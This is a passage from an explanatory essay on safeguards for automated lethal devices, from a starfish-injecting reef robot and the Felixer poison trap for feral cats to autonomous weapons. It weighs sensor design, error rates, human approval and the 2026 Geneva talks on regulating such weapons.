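Divers get most of their protection from the way the robot moves. Its needle reaches 0.9 metres straight down, so it cannot strike someone swimming above or beside it, although it could hit a hand resting on the coral. The camera works best 1.1 metres above the reef, which is too far for the needle, so after detecting a starfish the robot drops, injects and rises again in about five seconds. The camera's images are not clear within the needle's reach, so a hand that moves onto the coral during the drop might never appear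 in a sharp image.

ASME also describes RangerBot, a smaller successor that the team expected to cost about an eighth as much. Much of the saving came from replacing the acoustic sensors that measured the robot's speed over the seabed with cameras. This works in clear water, but a cloud of silt can disrupt recognition, distance measurement and navigation together because all three depend on cameras.

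### Asking a person before the injection

For COTSbot's first trial on living starfish, QUT planned to have a person verify every identification before the robot could inject. According to Australian Geographic, the team let the robot work alone after it had worked well under supervision. QUT's later *Eliminating invasive reef species* describes this type of robot as needing minimal human interaction once deployed.

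Human approval is good at stopping false targets, because most people can tell a starfish from a glove. It can also protect a diver whom the detector has missed, if the approver sees the whole image and not only the box around the starfish. But the approver relies on the same camera as the detector, so neither can see a hand that is outside the picture or behind a coral head. Approval also needs a data link, and a diver may move into danger after the approver has agreed.

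Approving injections also takes sustained attention. At 200 injections in eight hours, the approver would judge a picture every 2.4 minutes, and if 99 percent of the identifications were right, only two would be wrong. Someone who has agreed 150 times in a row may well agree the next time without looking closely. A team could test its approvers by occasionally adding an old picture with a diver's hand in it.

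The autonomous version kept a weaker form of review. When the software's confidence is too low to decide whether something is a starfish, the robot photographs it for a person to check later, and the answer is added to the robot's training material. This prevents some false targets with little extra work, but the reviewer never sees the mistakes the detector makes with high confidence. Also sending the reviewer a random sample of high-confidence identifications would expose some of these mistakes, but only after the robot had injected the target.

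A more cautious approach is to have people do the killing. Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Expanding our toolkit in the fight against crown-of-thorns starfish* describes an 11-day sea trial of new detection methods meant to guide human control teams to the starfish. If a detection is wrong, the diver loses time, but the error does not trigger an injection.

### A device that recognises cats by their shape

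The Felixer, made by the Australian company Thylation, is a solar-powered box that stands beside a track. It squirts a gel containing the poison 1080 onto the flank of a passing feral cat, which swallows the poison when it licks its fur. Australian wildlife evolved alongside plants that contain 1080, and many native species tolerate it better than cats do.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1, like the earlier models, contain a camera, but only to record what passed. The decision to fire comes from four laser rangefinders, or lidar sensors. Read, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming “Trap”*, explain the rules. The device fires only if an animal

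- interrupts two activation beams at the same time, which takes a body more than 23 centimetres high and 25 centimetres long;
- passes under a blocking beam 46 centimetres above the ground;
- has more than 6 centimetres of clearance under its belly, which a second blocking beam checks;
- crosses the beams nearly side-on and at a cat's walking pace.

If anything interrupts the top beam, the device holds fire for about a minute, in case a tall animal has merely crouched.

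This design protects an upright person without having to recognise one. An adult who walks past interrupts the top beam in darkness or daylight, whether wearing a striped suit, a reflective jacket or black clothes. The beams also run across the space the gel travels through, whereas the lionfish harvester's camera sat to one side of its spear. The Felixer takes 150 milliseconds to identify a target and less than 40 to trigger, and the gel covers the maximum range of 4 metres in about 67 more. A person therefore has only about a quarter of a second to step into the gel's path.

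The fixed measurements can also match animals that aren't targets. In trials with the firing mechanism switched off, the device classified 2 of 25 dogs as targets. One was a pug with roughly a cat's proportions, and the other was a larger dog that crouched below the top beam. Crouching kangaroos caused similar errors. A crawling toddler could also fit the measurements, though perhaps not the timing.

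A badly prepared site can disable part of the check. The device classified tammar wallabies as targets in 21 of 218 passes, mostly at one site where a rock blocked the bottom beam. A blocked beam is a much simpler problem than an unfamiliar diver, because the device could test its beams before arming itself and stay disarmed while any of them is blocked.

### Eleven wrong shots in thirty months

*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest count, 17,425 events, recorded with up to nine devices at a time in Sturt National Park, in the desert of New South Wales.

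| What passed the device | Passes | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| Feral cats | 1,144 | 292 |
| Foxes | 4 | 1 |
| Red kangaroos | 1,191 | 8 |
| Euros, another kind of kangaroo | 39 | 1 |
| Greater bilbies | 164 | 1 |
| Mice and hopping-mice | 5,519 | 0 |
| Birds | 1,134 | 0 |
| Rabbits | 645 | 0 |
| Dingoes | 52 | 0 |
| People | 273 | 0 |
| Vehicles | 2,389 | 0 |
| Windblown debris and moving plants | 3,527 | 1 |

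The single piece of debris was a tumbleweed in a dust storm. Pedler and colleagues report 99.93 percent target specificity, meaning that the device fired in only 11 of about 16,280 passes by things other than cats and foxes. That is an impressive record, but about 70 percent of those passes were mice, vehicles and debris, which rarely resemble a cat. The device fired in 0.41 percent of kangaroo passes in the conservative mode and 2.25 percent in the standard mode.

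The conservative mode also spared more cats. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 fired at 20 to 23 percent of passing cats in that mode, compared with 40 to 43 percent in standard mode. Developers face the same trade-off when they set a detector's threshold, but here they adjust measurements that anyone can check with a ruler and a stopwatch.

No device fired at a person in 273 passes. If the passes were independent, which they may not have been, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 1.1 percent. *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23* (Wayne, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a similar trial in Western Australia, the people detected were project field staff. Staff who walk past a familiar machine day after day provide little evidence about how it would respond to a visitor who sits down in front of it. The beams give a physical reason to expect few errors on upright adults, which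 is probably stronger evidence than the count.

A device's errors can be too rare to show up in a small trial. Read and colleagues recorded four passes by woylies, small marsupials also known as brush-tailed bettongs, and 48 by a related species, and the device targeted none of them. Wayne and colleagues recorded roughly 2,600 detections of woylies, and the device mistook 18 for cats. At that error rate of 0.7 percent, 52 passes would usually produce no errors.

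In other field trials, the devices fired only at cats. *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) describes a six-week trial of 20 devices in a fenced desert paddock. They fired in 33 of 43 passes by cats and in none of 1,024 passes by anything else, including a few people. Landscape South Australia's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* reports that six devices on a Kangaroo Island farm fired at 13 of 20 cats and did not fire in more than 1,300 encounters with other animals.

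Not all the researchers were independent of the manufacturer. John Read, a co-author of the desert studies, heads Thylation, the company that develops and sells the device, as he declares in a later paper. He also reviewed the Western Australian report. The studies do report results unfavourable to the device, including the worst one for its accuracy, and the photographs make errors much easier to verify than they are for COTSbot.

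### The same measurements among other animals

That worst result comes from a Tasmanian trial of the device without poison, reported in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022). Nearly all the data came from the device's aggressive setting, which favours hitting cats over sparing other animals.

| Animal | Passes | Share taken for a cat |
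|---|---|---|
| Feral cat | not given here | 48.1% |
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23.1% |
| Common wombat | 25 | 12% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 45 | 6.7% |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.2% |
| Eastern quoll | 154 | 0% |

The beams separated quolls from cats almost perfectly, although the researchers had expected trouble with these carnivorous marsupials, which are close to a cat in size. Quolls have shorter legs and tend to bound past. Tasmanian devils are similar to cats in shape and gait, and the device identified nearly a quarter of passing devils as targets. Fixed measurements can therefore fail in a new place just as learned ones do, but people can work out why fixed ones failed because they know which measurements the device used.

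This study provides no error rate for people because Rickards and colleagues removed activations by people, vehicles and unidentified objects before the analysis. That made sense for a study of wildlife, but a safety study would have to keep those activations, especially the unidentified ones.

Practitioners reported further mistakes as the device moved into wetter country, where it fired at koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs (Reardon-Smith, 2025, *The bush turkey among the cats*). These animals also fit the description of a "cat-like shape moving in a cat-like way".

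### Adding a trained camera

Thylation responded by adding a trained camera to version 3.2. According to the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions' *Feral cat management tool*, the current Australian guidance, older units rely on rangefinders and newer ones use camera-based recognition and lidar. Australian Wildlife Conservancy, a conservation group that helped develop the camera version, says the camera learned from pictures to tell cats from local species, and claims a rate of wrong detections of "almost zero".

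In the Sturt trial, version 3.2 made no wrong shots in 601 nights of use and fired at 43.9 percent of passing cats. The older versions made 11 wrong shots in 4,723 nights. At their rate, one would expect 1.4 in 601 nights, and the chance of seeing none would be

e^(−1.4) ≈ 0.25.

A device no better than the old ones would therefore have had about a one in four chance of a clean record. The camera may well be a large improvement, but this trial was too short to show it.

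Requiring the beams and the camera to agree could reduce errors sharply. Suppose the beams wrongly accept 2.25 percent of kangaroos, as in standard mode, and the camera wrongly accepts 2 percent. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same kangaroo in only 0.045 percent of passes. But they sometimes fail together, as at a rainforest site Reardon-Smith describes, where heavy rain splashed mud onto both the camera and the beam sensors until a ranger stood the unit on artificial grass.

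Unfamiliar surroundings are also a problem for the camera. Reardon-Smith reports that practitioners have to train the software in each new setting and generally run it for several months without firing, until it stops mistaking other animals for cats. One park employee complained that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm".

The national guidance requires at least two weeks of this photo-only operation before the poison is loaded. It forbids firing if the device has wrongly identified more than 0.5 percent of other species as targets. The devices in Sturt National Park recorded about 3.75 events a night, so one device would record about 53 in two weeks. A single error would exceed the limit, but two weeks without an error would show only that the error rate is below about 6 percent. Showing that it is below 0.5 percent would take about 600 independent events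 without an error, or 160 nights.

The photo-only period is an even weaker test for people, because at the rate in Sturt National Park a device would encounter only about one person in two weeks and five in three months. The period can reveal that the software mistakes local wallabies for cats, but it reveals little about whether the software mistakes people for cats. A team could test this in an afternoon by asking adults and children to walk, crawl, sit and lie in front of an unloaded device.

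### Safeguards that do not depend on training pictures

COTSbot and the Felixer have several protections that work even if the training images were poor. The table shows what each protection can do about the two errors.

| Safeguard | False target | Missed person | Main cost | Does it fail with the camera? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock or empty magazine | Stops it while locked | Stops the strike while locked | No pests killed until someone releases it | No |
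| Human approval | Usually stops it | Stops the strike if the person is visible | Staff time, delay and a data link | Partly, because the approver uses its pictures |
| Second kind of sensor | Stops it if the two must agree | Stops the strike if it detects the person | Equipment, upkeep and lost targets | Sometimes, as with mud on both |
| Short reach in a fixed direction | Limits who can be hit | Limits who can be hit | The machine must get close to the pest | No |
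| Closed area | Keeps people away | Keeps people away | Lost access, signs and patrols | No |
| Weak or selective strike | Reduces the injury | Reduces the injury | Few strikes kill the pest and spare people | No |

A mechanical lock, like the one in the WPI requirements, is useful only if the software cannot open it. The Felixer has a simple equivalent, since all its poison is in sealed cartridges that staff load. In the main Sturt trial, Pedler and colleagues knew of 24 cats that survived a shot, 18 of them because staff had not loaded enough cartridges. The mechanism fired loudly, but no gel came out. Leaving the magazine empty while people work nearby would protect them from any software error.

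A loaded mechanism can also fire late. In one case, a faulty latch did not release the Felixer's firing spring at once, and the gel came out too slowly to reach the cat. If a similar fault delayed a spear, it might fire after the fish had gone and a diver had taken its place. A lock should therefore hold the spear in place as well as interrupt the signal to the trigger.

A second sensor doesn't have to recognise people if they carry something it can detect. Recent Felixers will not fire at any animal while a Bluetooth pet collar is nearby, according to the Invasive Species Council, an Australian conservation group. This guards against both errors, because the Felixer holds fire even if its camera has misidentified the pet or failed to detect it. It does not protect a pet whose collar is missing or has a flat battery. Divers could carry a similar tag, but it would have to use sound, because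 Bluetooth signals hardly travel through sea water. A lionfish robot that holds fire whenever it detects a tag would protect the customers of a dive school that hands out tags, but not a snorkeller who swims over from the beach without one.

Closing an area protects everyone who stays out of it, with or without a tag. Read and colleagues placed their poison-firing devices at least 5 kilometres from any home and put up warning signs. On land, managers can close roads, as they did for the Western Australian trials. Closing a reef is harder because people can arrive from any direction, and dive operators may object. People may also enter a closed area on purpose. Western Australia's Department of Biodiversity, Conservation and Attractions lists human interference as a security and safety risk for Felixers.

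The closed area may also need to be much larger than the machine's reach. The Felixer's gel travels at most 4 metres, but collared cats that died after a shot lay 230 to 700 metres away. Pedler and colleagues estimate that others went as far as 1,300 metres, carrying traces of poison on their fur. They therefore advise caution near homes and public places. A spear that stays attached to its robot avoids this problem, unless a wounded fish carries off the tip.

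### A strike that a person would survive

Every safeguard against hitting someone can fail, so the consequences of a hit matter too. The early Felixer cartridge held 12 milligrams of 1080. Read and colleagues calculate that an 18-kilogram child would have to swallow three doses to reach a lethal amount, and a 75-kilogram adult would have to swallow 12.5. Both figures come to 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Current cartridges hold 8 milligrams, so a lethal amount would be 4.5 doses for the child and about 19 for the adult.

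The skin absorbs little of the poison, and people do not lick their clothes clean as cats do. One shot is therefore very unlikely to kill anyone, although a smaller dose could still make a child ill. This protection does not depend on the camera, so it works equally well whether the device mistakes a person for a target or fails to detect that a person is there. The gel, which leaves the device at 60 metres per second, might also injure an eye.

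A dose that is safe for one species can kill another. Pedler and colleagues estimate that a 25-kilogram red kangaroo would need ten cartridges to reach the dose that kills half the animals. With the figure Rickards and colleagues use for eastern grey kangaroos, 0.29 milligrams per kilogram, a single cartridge reaches that level in an animal of

8 / 0.29 ≈ 28 kg.

Developers who describe a strike as harmless should check that claim for each protected class, including its smallest and most vulnerable members. For people, this means checking it for small children as well as average adults.

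COTSbot's bile salts are harmless to everything else on the reef, according to IEEE Spectrum. The injection could still injure a diver, because the needle that went through the laboratory's vinyl floor would probably also go through a diving glove. A mechanical spear is even harder to make safe, since the force that pierces a lionfish will also pierce a hand. On such a machine, a short reach and a lock that a person controls must provide much of the safety that the Felixer gets from its mild poison.

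## Protected people in armed conflict

On a reef or beside a desert track, every person is off limits at all times, so a machine that always detected people could hold fire near them. In war, "person" does not work as the protected class, because the law permits attacks on some people and forbids attacks on others, and a person can move between the two groups within seconds.

International humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that govern the conduct of war, protects people because of their status or their conduct. Civilians have protected status but lose that protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Military medics also have protected status, although they wear uniforms and may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Ordinary soldiers gain protection when they surrender, fall into enemy hands or are too badly wounded to fight.

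Identifying a lawful target is only part of the decision to attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the attacker must also avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Whether harm is disproportionate depends on the military advantage the attacker expects, which a camera cannot record.

### One soldier, a minute apart

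At 10:00 a soldier firing his rifle from a trench at troops across a field is a lawful target. At 10:01 he has thrown the rifle away and is standing in the open with his right arm raised and his left arm broken. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. This rule now protects the soldier, although his face, uniform and helmet are the same as a minute earlier.

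Suppose a drone's detector gives a man a "soldier" score of 0.80 in a trench, where earth and shadow hide most of his body, and 0.97 when he comes into the open to surrender. His score has risen just as he has become protected. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. People who surrender have to come out of hiding, so a detector of soldiers may well find them more easily than those who keep fighting.

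The developers could add pictures of surrendering soldiers as a protected class. This would help with the clearest cases, such as a man holding up both hands and a white cloth. But a man throwing a grenade also has one arm in the air. Suppose the training set contains 100 nearly identical pictures of a soldier with a raised arm, of whom 70 are surrendering and 30 are throwing something. If the detector gives them all the same surrender score p, the average cross-entropy loss is

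L = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. A million more pictures of this kind would not separate the two groups. They would only bring the score closer to 0.7, and any threshold would treat all the soldiers alike. With a veto threshold of 0.05 the drone would spare everyone with a raised arm. A lionfish robot can afford that much caution, but troops under grenade attack cannot, and their enemies would soon learn to advance with one arm up.

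Video would settle many of these cases, because a program that tracked the soldier could take account of the discarded rifle. Others would remain hard, because the law is usually read as allowing an attack on a sleeping soldier but not on one unconscious from a wound, and the two can look the same from above. Somebody has to judge what the soldier is doing and what has just happened around him, and keep judging until the weapon strikes. The protocol requires attackers to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. A missile that flies for 20 seconds and cannot be diverted has the same fault as the WPI harvester's controller, which ignored new information once its firing sequence had begun.

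The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when it is unclear whether they are one. A detector with only the labels "soldier" and "civilian", whose scores add up to 1, might give a shepherd with a long stick 0.6 for "soldier". A program that acts on the higher score would fire. To comply with the rule, its developers would have to make "civilian" the default and require strong evidence to override it, but the protocol sets no numerical threshold for that evidence.

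### What a camera can recognise

Training images are most useful when protected people or places have a visible mark or a fixed shape. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal are simple, high-contrast signs designed to be recognized at a distance, so a detector for them should be fairly easy to train. It could also learn to recognize ambulances, tented field hospitals and school playgrounds. Detecting any of these can be used to block a strike. The absence of an emblem doesn't show that a person is unprotected, since civilians don't wear one and medics sometimes cover theirs for fear of drawing fire.

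Distance limits this protection too. If a drone is 1,000 metres from an ambulance and its camera has a 60-degree view, the picture covers a width of about 1,155 metres. If the picture is 4,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers 29 centimetres, so a red cross one metre wide is only three or four pixels wide, and a medic's armband is less than one. Zooming in to a 5-degree view widens the cross to about 46 pixels, but the picture then covers only 87 metres and may leave out a stretcher party nearby.

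A building's status can also change with little change in its appearance. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, according to Air Force Times. The building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it from the rest of the site, sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report in which US officials said an investigation had found the United States responsible.

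No image recogniser is known to have chosen the school as a target. People briefed on the early findings told CNN that the military had worked out the coordinates from old intelligence, and former officials blamed the people who maintained the data rather than AI. But the case shows that even an accurate picture of a building may reveal little about its use. The school had its own website, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying it as a school. Some targeting experts hope that an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps would catch such errors. Blocking strikes on this basis seems easy and sensible, although the check would miss sites not yet on the map, such as a clinic that opened in a cellar last week.

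### A signal instead of a picture

Machines can detect some signs of protected status without a camera. The rules annexed to Additional Protocol I already let medical aircraft identify themselves by radio and radar transponder, and medical ships send an underwater sound signal to submarines. Since 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been developing a digital emblem to mark the servers and networks of hospitals and Red Cross organisations as protected from cyberattack.

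Felix Linker and David Basin of ETH Zurich published one design in 2023. Roughly, it works like this:

1. A hospital writes a short statement that the computer at a certain address is protected, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
2. An authority, such as a government, confirms with its own signature that the key belongs to a protected organisation.
3. The hospital's computer makes the signed statements available over the ordinary internet.
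4. An attacker's software looks for them before it acts, and checks the signatures with keys that the authority has made public.

Anyone can paint a red cross on a truck, but forging these digital signatures would require a signer's secret key. Checking a signature gives a yes or no answer, with no confidence score, and fog or an odd camera angle doesn't affect the result. Linker and Basin also designed the emblem so that attackers can check for it without revealing themselves, since few would check otherwise.

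Like the tags for pets and divers, the emblem protects only hospitals that display it. It also works only if attackers want to obey the law. An ambulance could in principle broadcast a signed position to drones in a similar way, but the broadcast would also help an enemy who targets ambulances, and jamming could block it. None of this helps the soldier who raises his arm to surrender, because no authority could have signed a decision he made ten seconds ago.

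### Military recognisers in changed conditions

Military recognition software has done badly when conditions changed, even with objects whose status is not in question. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 Defense One article, reports the best-known case, described by Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official. An experimental program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another sensor that looked almost straight down on several missiles. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own estimate was 90 percent.

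His second figure could mean that the program's average confidence was 0.9. In that case, its scores implied 10 errors in 100, but it made 75. The figure could also mean that the program was highly confident in 90 cases out of 100. At most 25 of those were right, so at least 65 were confident mistakes. Either way, the developers could not have relied on the scores to filter out the errors, and the proof about ReLU networks helps explain why.

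This is a general's summary from memory, in round numbers. He didn't say how many images there were, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell which change lowered the score. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but the original account described only a test with a second sensor.

In the same article, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, attributes the problem to having too many training images from one vantage point and too few from others. Carmakers can photograph more pedestrians, but nobody can easily photograph Russian missiles from every side. Pictures of people surrendering to a drone must be even scarcer. A military could stage them with actors, but staged pictures may differ from real ones, as tourist photographs of starfish differed from what working divers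 filmed.

In the other well-known story, which is about people, developers trained a sensor for a week to identify Marines, then put it in an exposed place and had the Marines try to approach undetected. The sensor failed to detect one pair who somersaulted towards it for 300 yards and another who crept up under a cardboard box, giggling. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) summarises it.

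It is also an anecdote, with no count of how many ordinary approaches the sensor caught. Such misses would endanger people if the detector were used to veto strikes. Wounded people crawl, lie under blankets or are held up by two comrades, all of which are probably as rare in training footage as somersaults.

Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains more systematically why this happens. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data its developers used to build and test it. Such data are hard to get in war, because conditions are harsh and keep changing, and the enemy tries to deceive the sensors. Holland Michel concludes that some failures are certain to occur, but that developers cannot anticipate what they will be.

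Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates the difference between errors that testing reveals and errors that it misses. If tests show that a camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting. In a company's October 2020 demonstration, a program that the presenter praised for distinguishing military from civilian vehicles marked a walking person and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers can also act on an error without having seen the original data. Holland Michel gives the example of soldiers relying on a reconnaissance drone's mistaken rating of an area as almost empty of civilians.

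The UNIDIR study describes kinds of failure but does not measure how often they happen. The closest figures are for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting and intelligence platform. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, the same pattern as in the rain and fog tests of car detectors. The software may well have improved since then.

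Self-driving cars offer recent evidence about the opposite mistake, detecting something that isn't there. Cummings (2026) reports that in half of these cars' crashes another vehicle hits them from behind, compared with around 30 percent for human drivers, and suspects that many of the cars braked for obstacles that did not exist. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because self-driving cars may just avoid more of the other kinds of crash. If human drivers have 30 rear-end crashes and 70 others, a car that has the same 30 and avoids 40 of the others also reaches 50 percent. A greater worry for weapons is that nobody knows what causes the false detections, although there is some evidence that shadows do. Carmakers can at least recover the car and its recordings, which an army often can't do with a drone.

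### Whether to prohibit, test or deploy

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In *No weapon, technology or method of war* (2026), a statement to the UN Security Council, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric described the principle as keeping the conduct of hostilities within the limits of human control. Under the proposed ban, nobody would have to teach a machine to recognise a surrender, because no machine would be allowed to choose a person as its target.

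A critic can answer that an artillery shell can't detect a surrender either. A gun crew 20 kilometres away may see less of the soldier than a drone's camera can capture, so a ban could leave the less discriminate weapon in use. The ICRC's case depends on who makes the choice, because the crew decide where and when to fire, whereas a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where.

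Even under the ban, a weapon restricted to tanks or drones would have to recognize the people around them and avoid striking them. Holland Michel told Popular Science that if incomplete data lead such a weapon to target personnel, "you're back to square one". As on the reef, the protected class would be every person, and their protection would depend on recall.

The United States relies on testing and human judgement instead. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions and against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Commanders can exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what to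 send the weapon, and the directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

This approach usefully requires evidence about the complete weapon, just as the braking tests evaluated complete cars, and it allows for designs that turn out to be safer than today's. But a commander who correctly judges a trench to be a lawful target at 10:00 has not assessed a surrender that happens at 10:01, and no person will assess it if the weapon works alone from then on. Testing also can't rule out failures that the testers did not think of.

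Human judgement also takes expertise and time. A US general told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI planning tools made subtle errors in an experiment, such as choosing a sensor that didn't suit the weather, and that he expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future. Those tools plan operations rather than recognise targets, but a subtle error in a target file would be just as hard to spot. The Pentagon cut the staff of its centre for protecting civilians by about 90 percent in early 2026, according to a Politico report cited by Air Force Times. Such cuts weaken a policy that depends on human judgement, even if its wording stays the same.

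Others argue that machines could strike fewer civilians than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made this case since the 2000s. A robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can wait until the situation is clear, while a frightened soldier might shoot first. It also does not act out of anger or revenge. Arkin rightly compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave, some of whom commit atrocities. The Minab strike supports his argument up to a point, since a simple automatic check might have caught what people overlooked.

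In the measurements so far, human analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven, and the gap was wider in bad weather if the analysts' own accuracy didn't drop. This doesn't refute Arkin, because he was writing about machines not yet built and because identifying objects is a different task from sparing civilians. A fair test would show soldiers and machines the same scenes, including people who are surrendering or wounded, and count the protected people each would have struck. Neither the Maven figures nor Simpson's account is close to such a test.

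A lower error rate could still come with more deaths if machines make more strikes possible. In a hypothetical case, soldiers harm civilians in 4 of 100 strikes. Machines halve that rate but allow 500 strikes in the same time, so 10 strikes harm civilians. Such a pace is realistic, since US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign with Maven's help. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) raises the broader objection that removing soldiers from the battlefield creates fundamental problems of its own. A government that can fight without losing its own people has less reason to avoid a war, however accurate its weapons' detectors are.

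### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. The convention's expert group was told to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature" (Digital Watch, *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*), which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

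The group adopted its final report on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting (UN, 2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states were in agreement. The convention's review conference, held every five years, then met in Geneva from 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on the conference to allow one year for negotiating a binding protocol. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations.

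Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) also blamed the United States for weakening the text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

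Nakamitsu has some grounds for optimism, because the group may now draft an instrument, where before it could only list elements. But the convention works by consensus, so one state can hold up the rest in 2028, as one did in 2026. Most governments want to go further, and in October 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate. They could negotiate outside the convention, as countries did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the leading developers.
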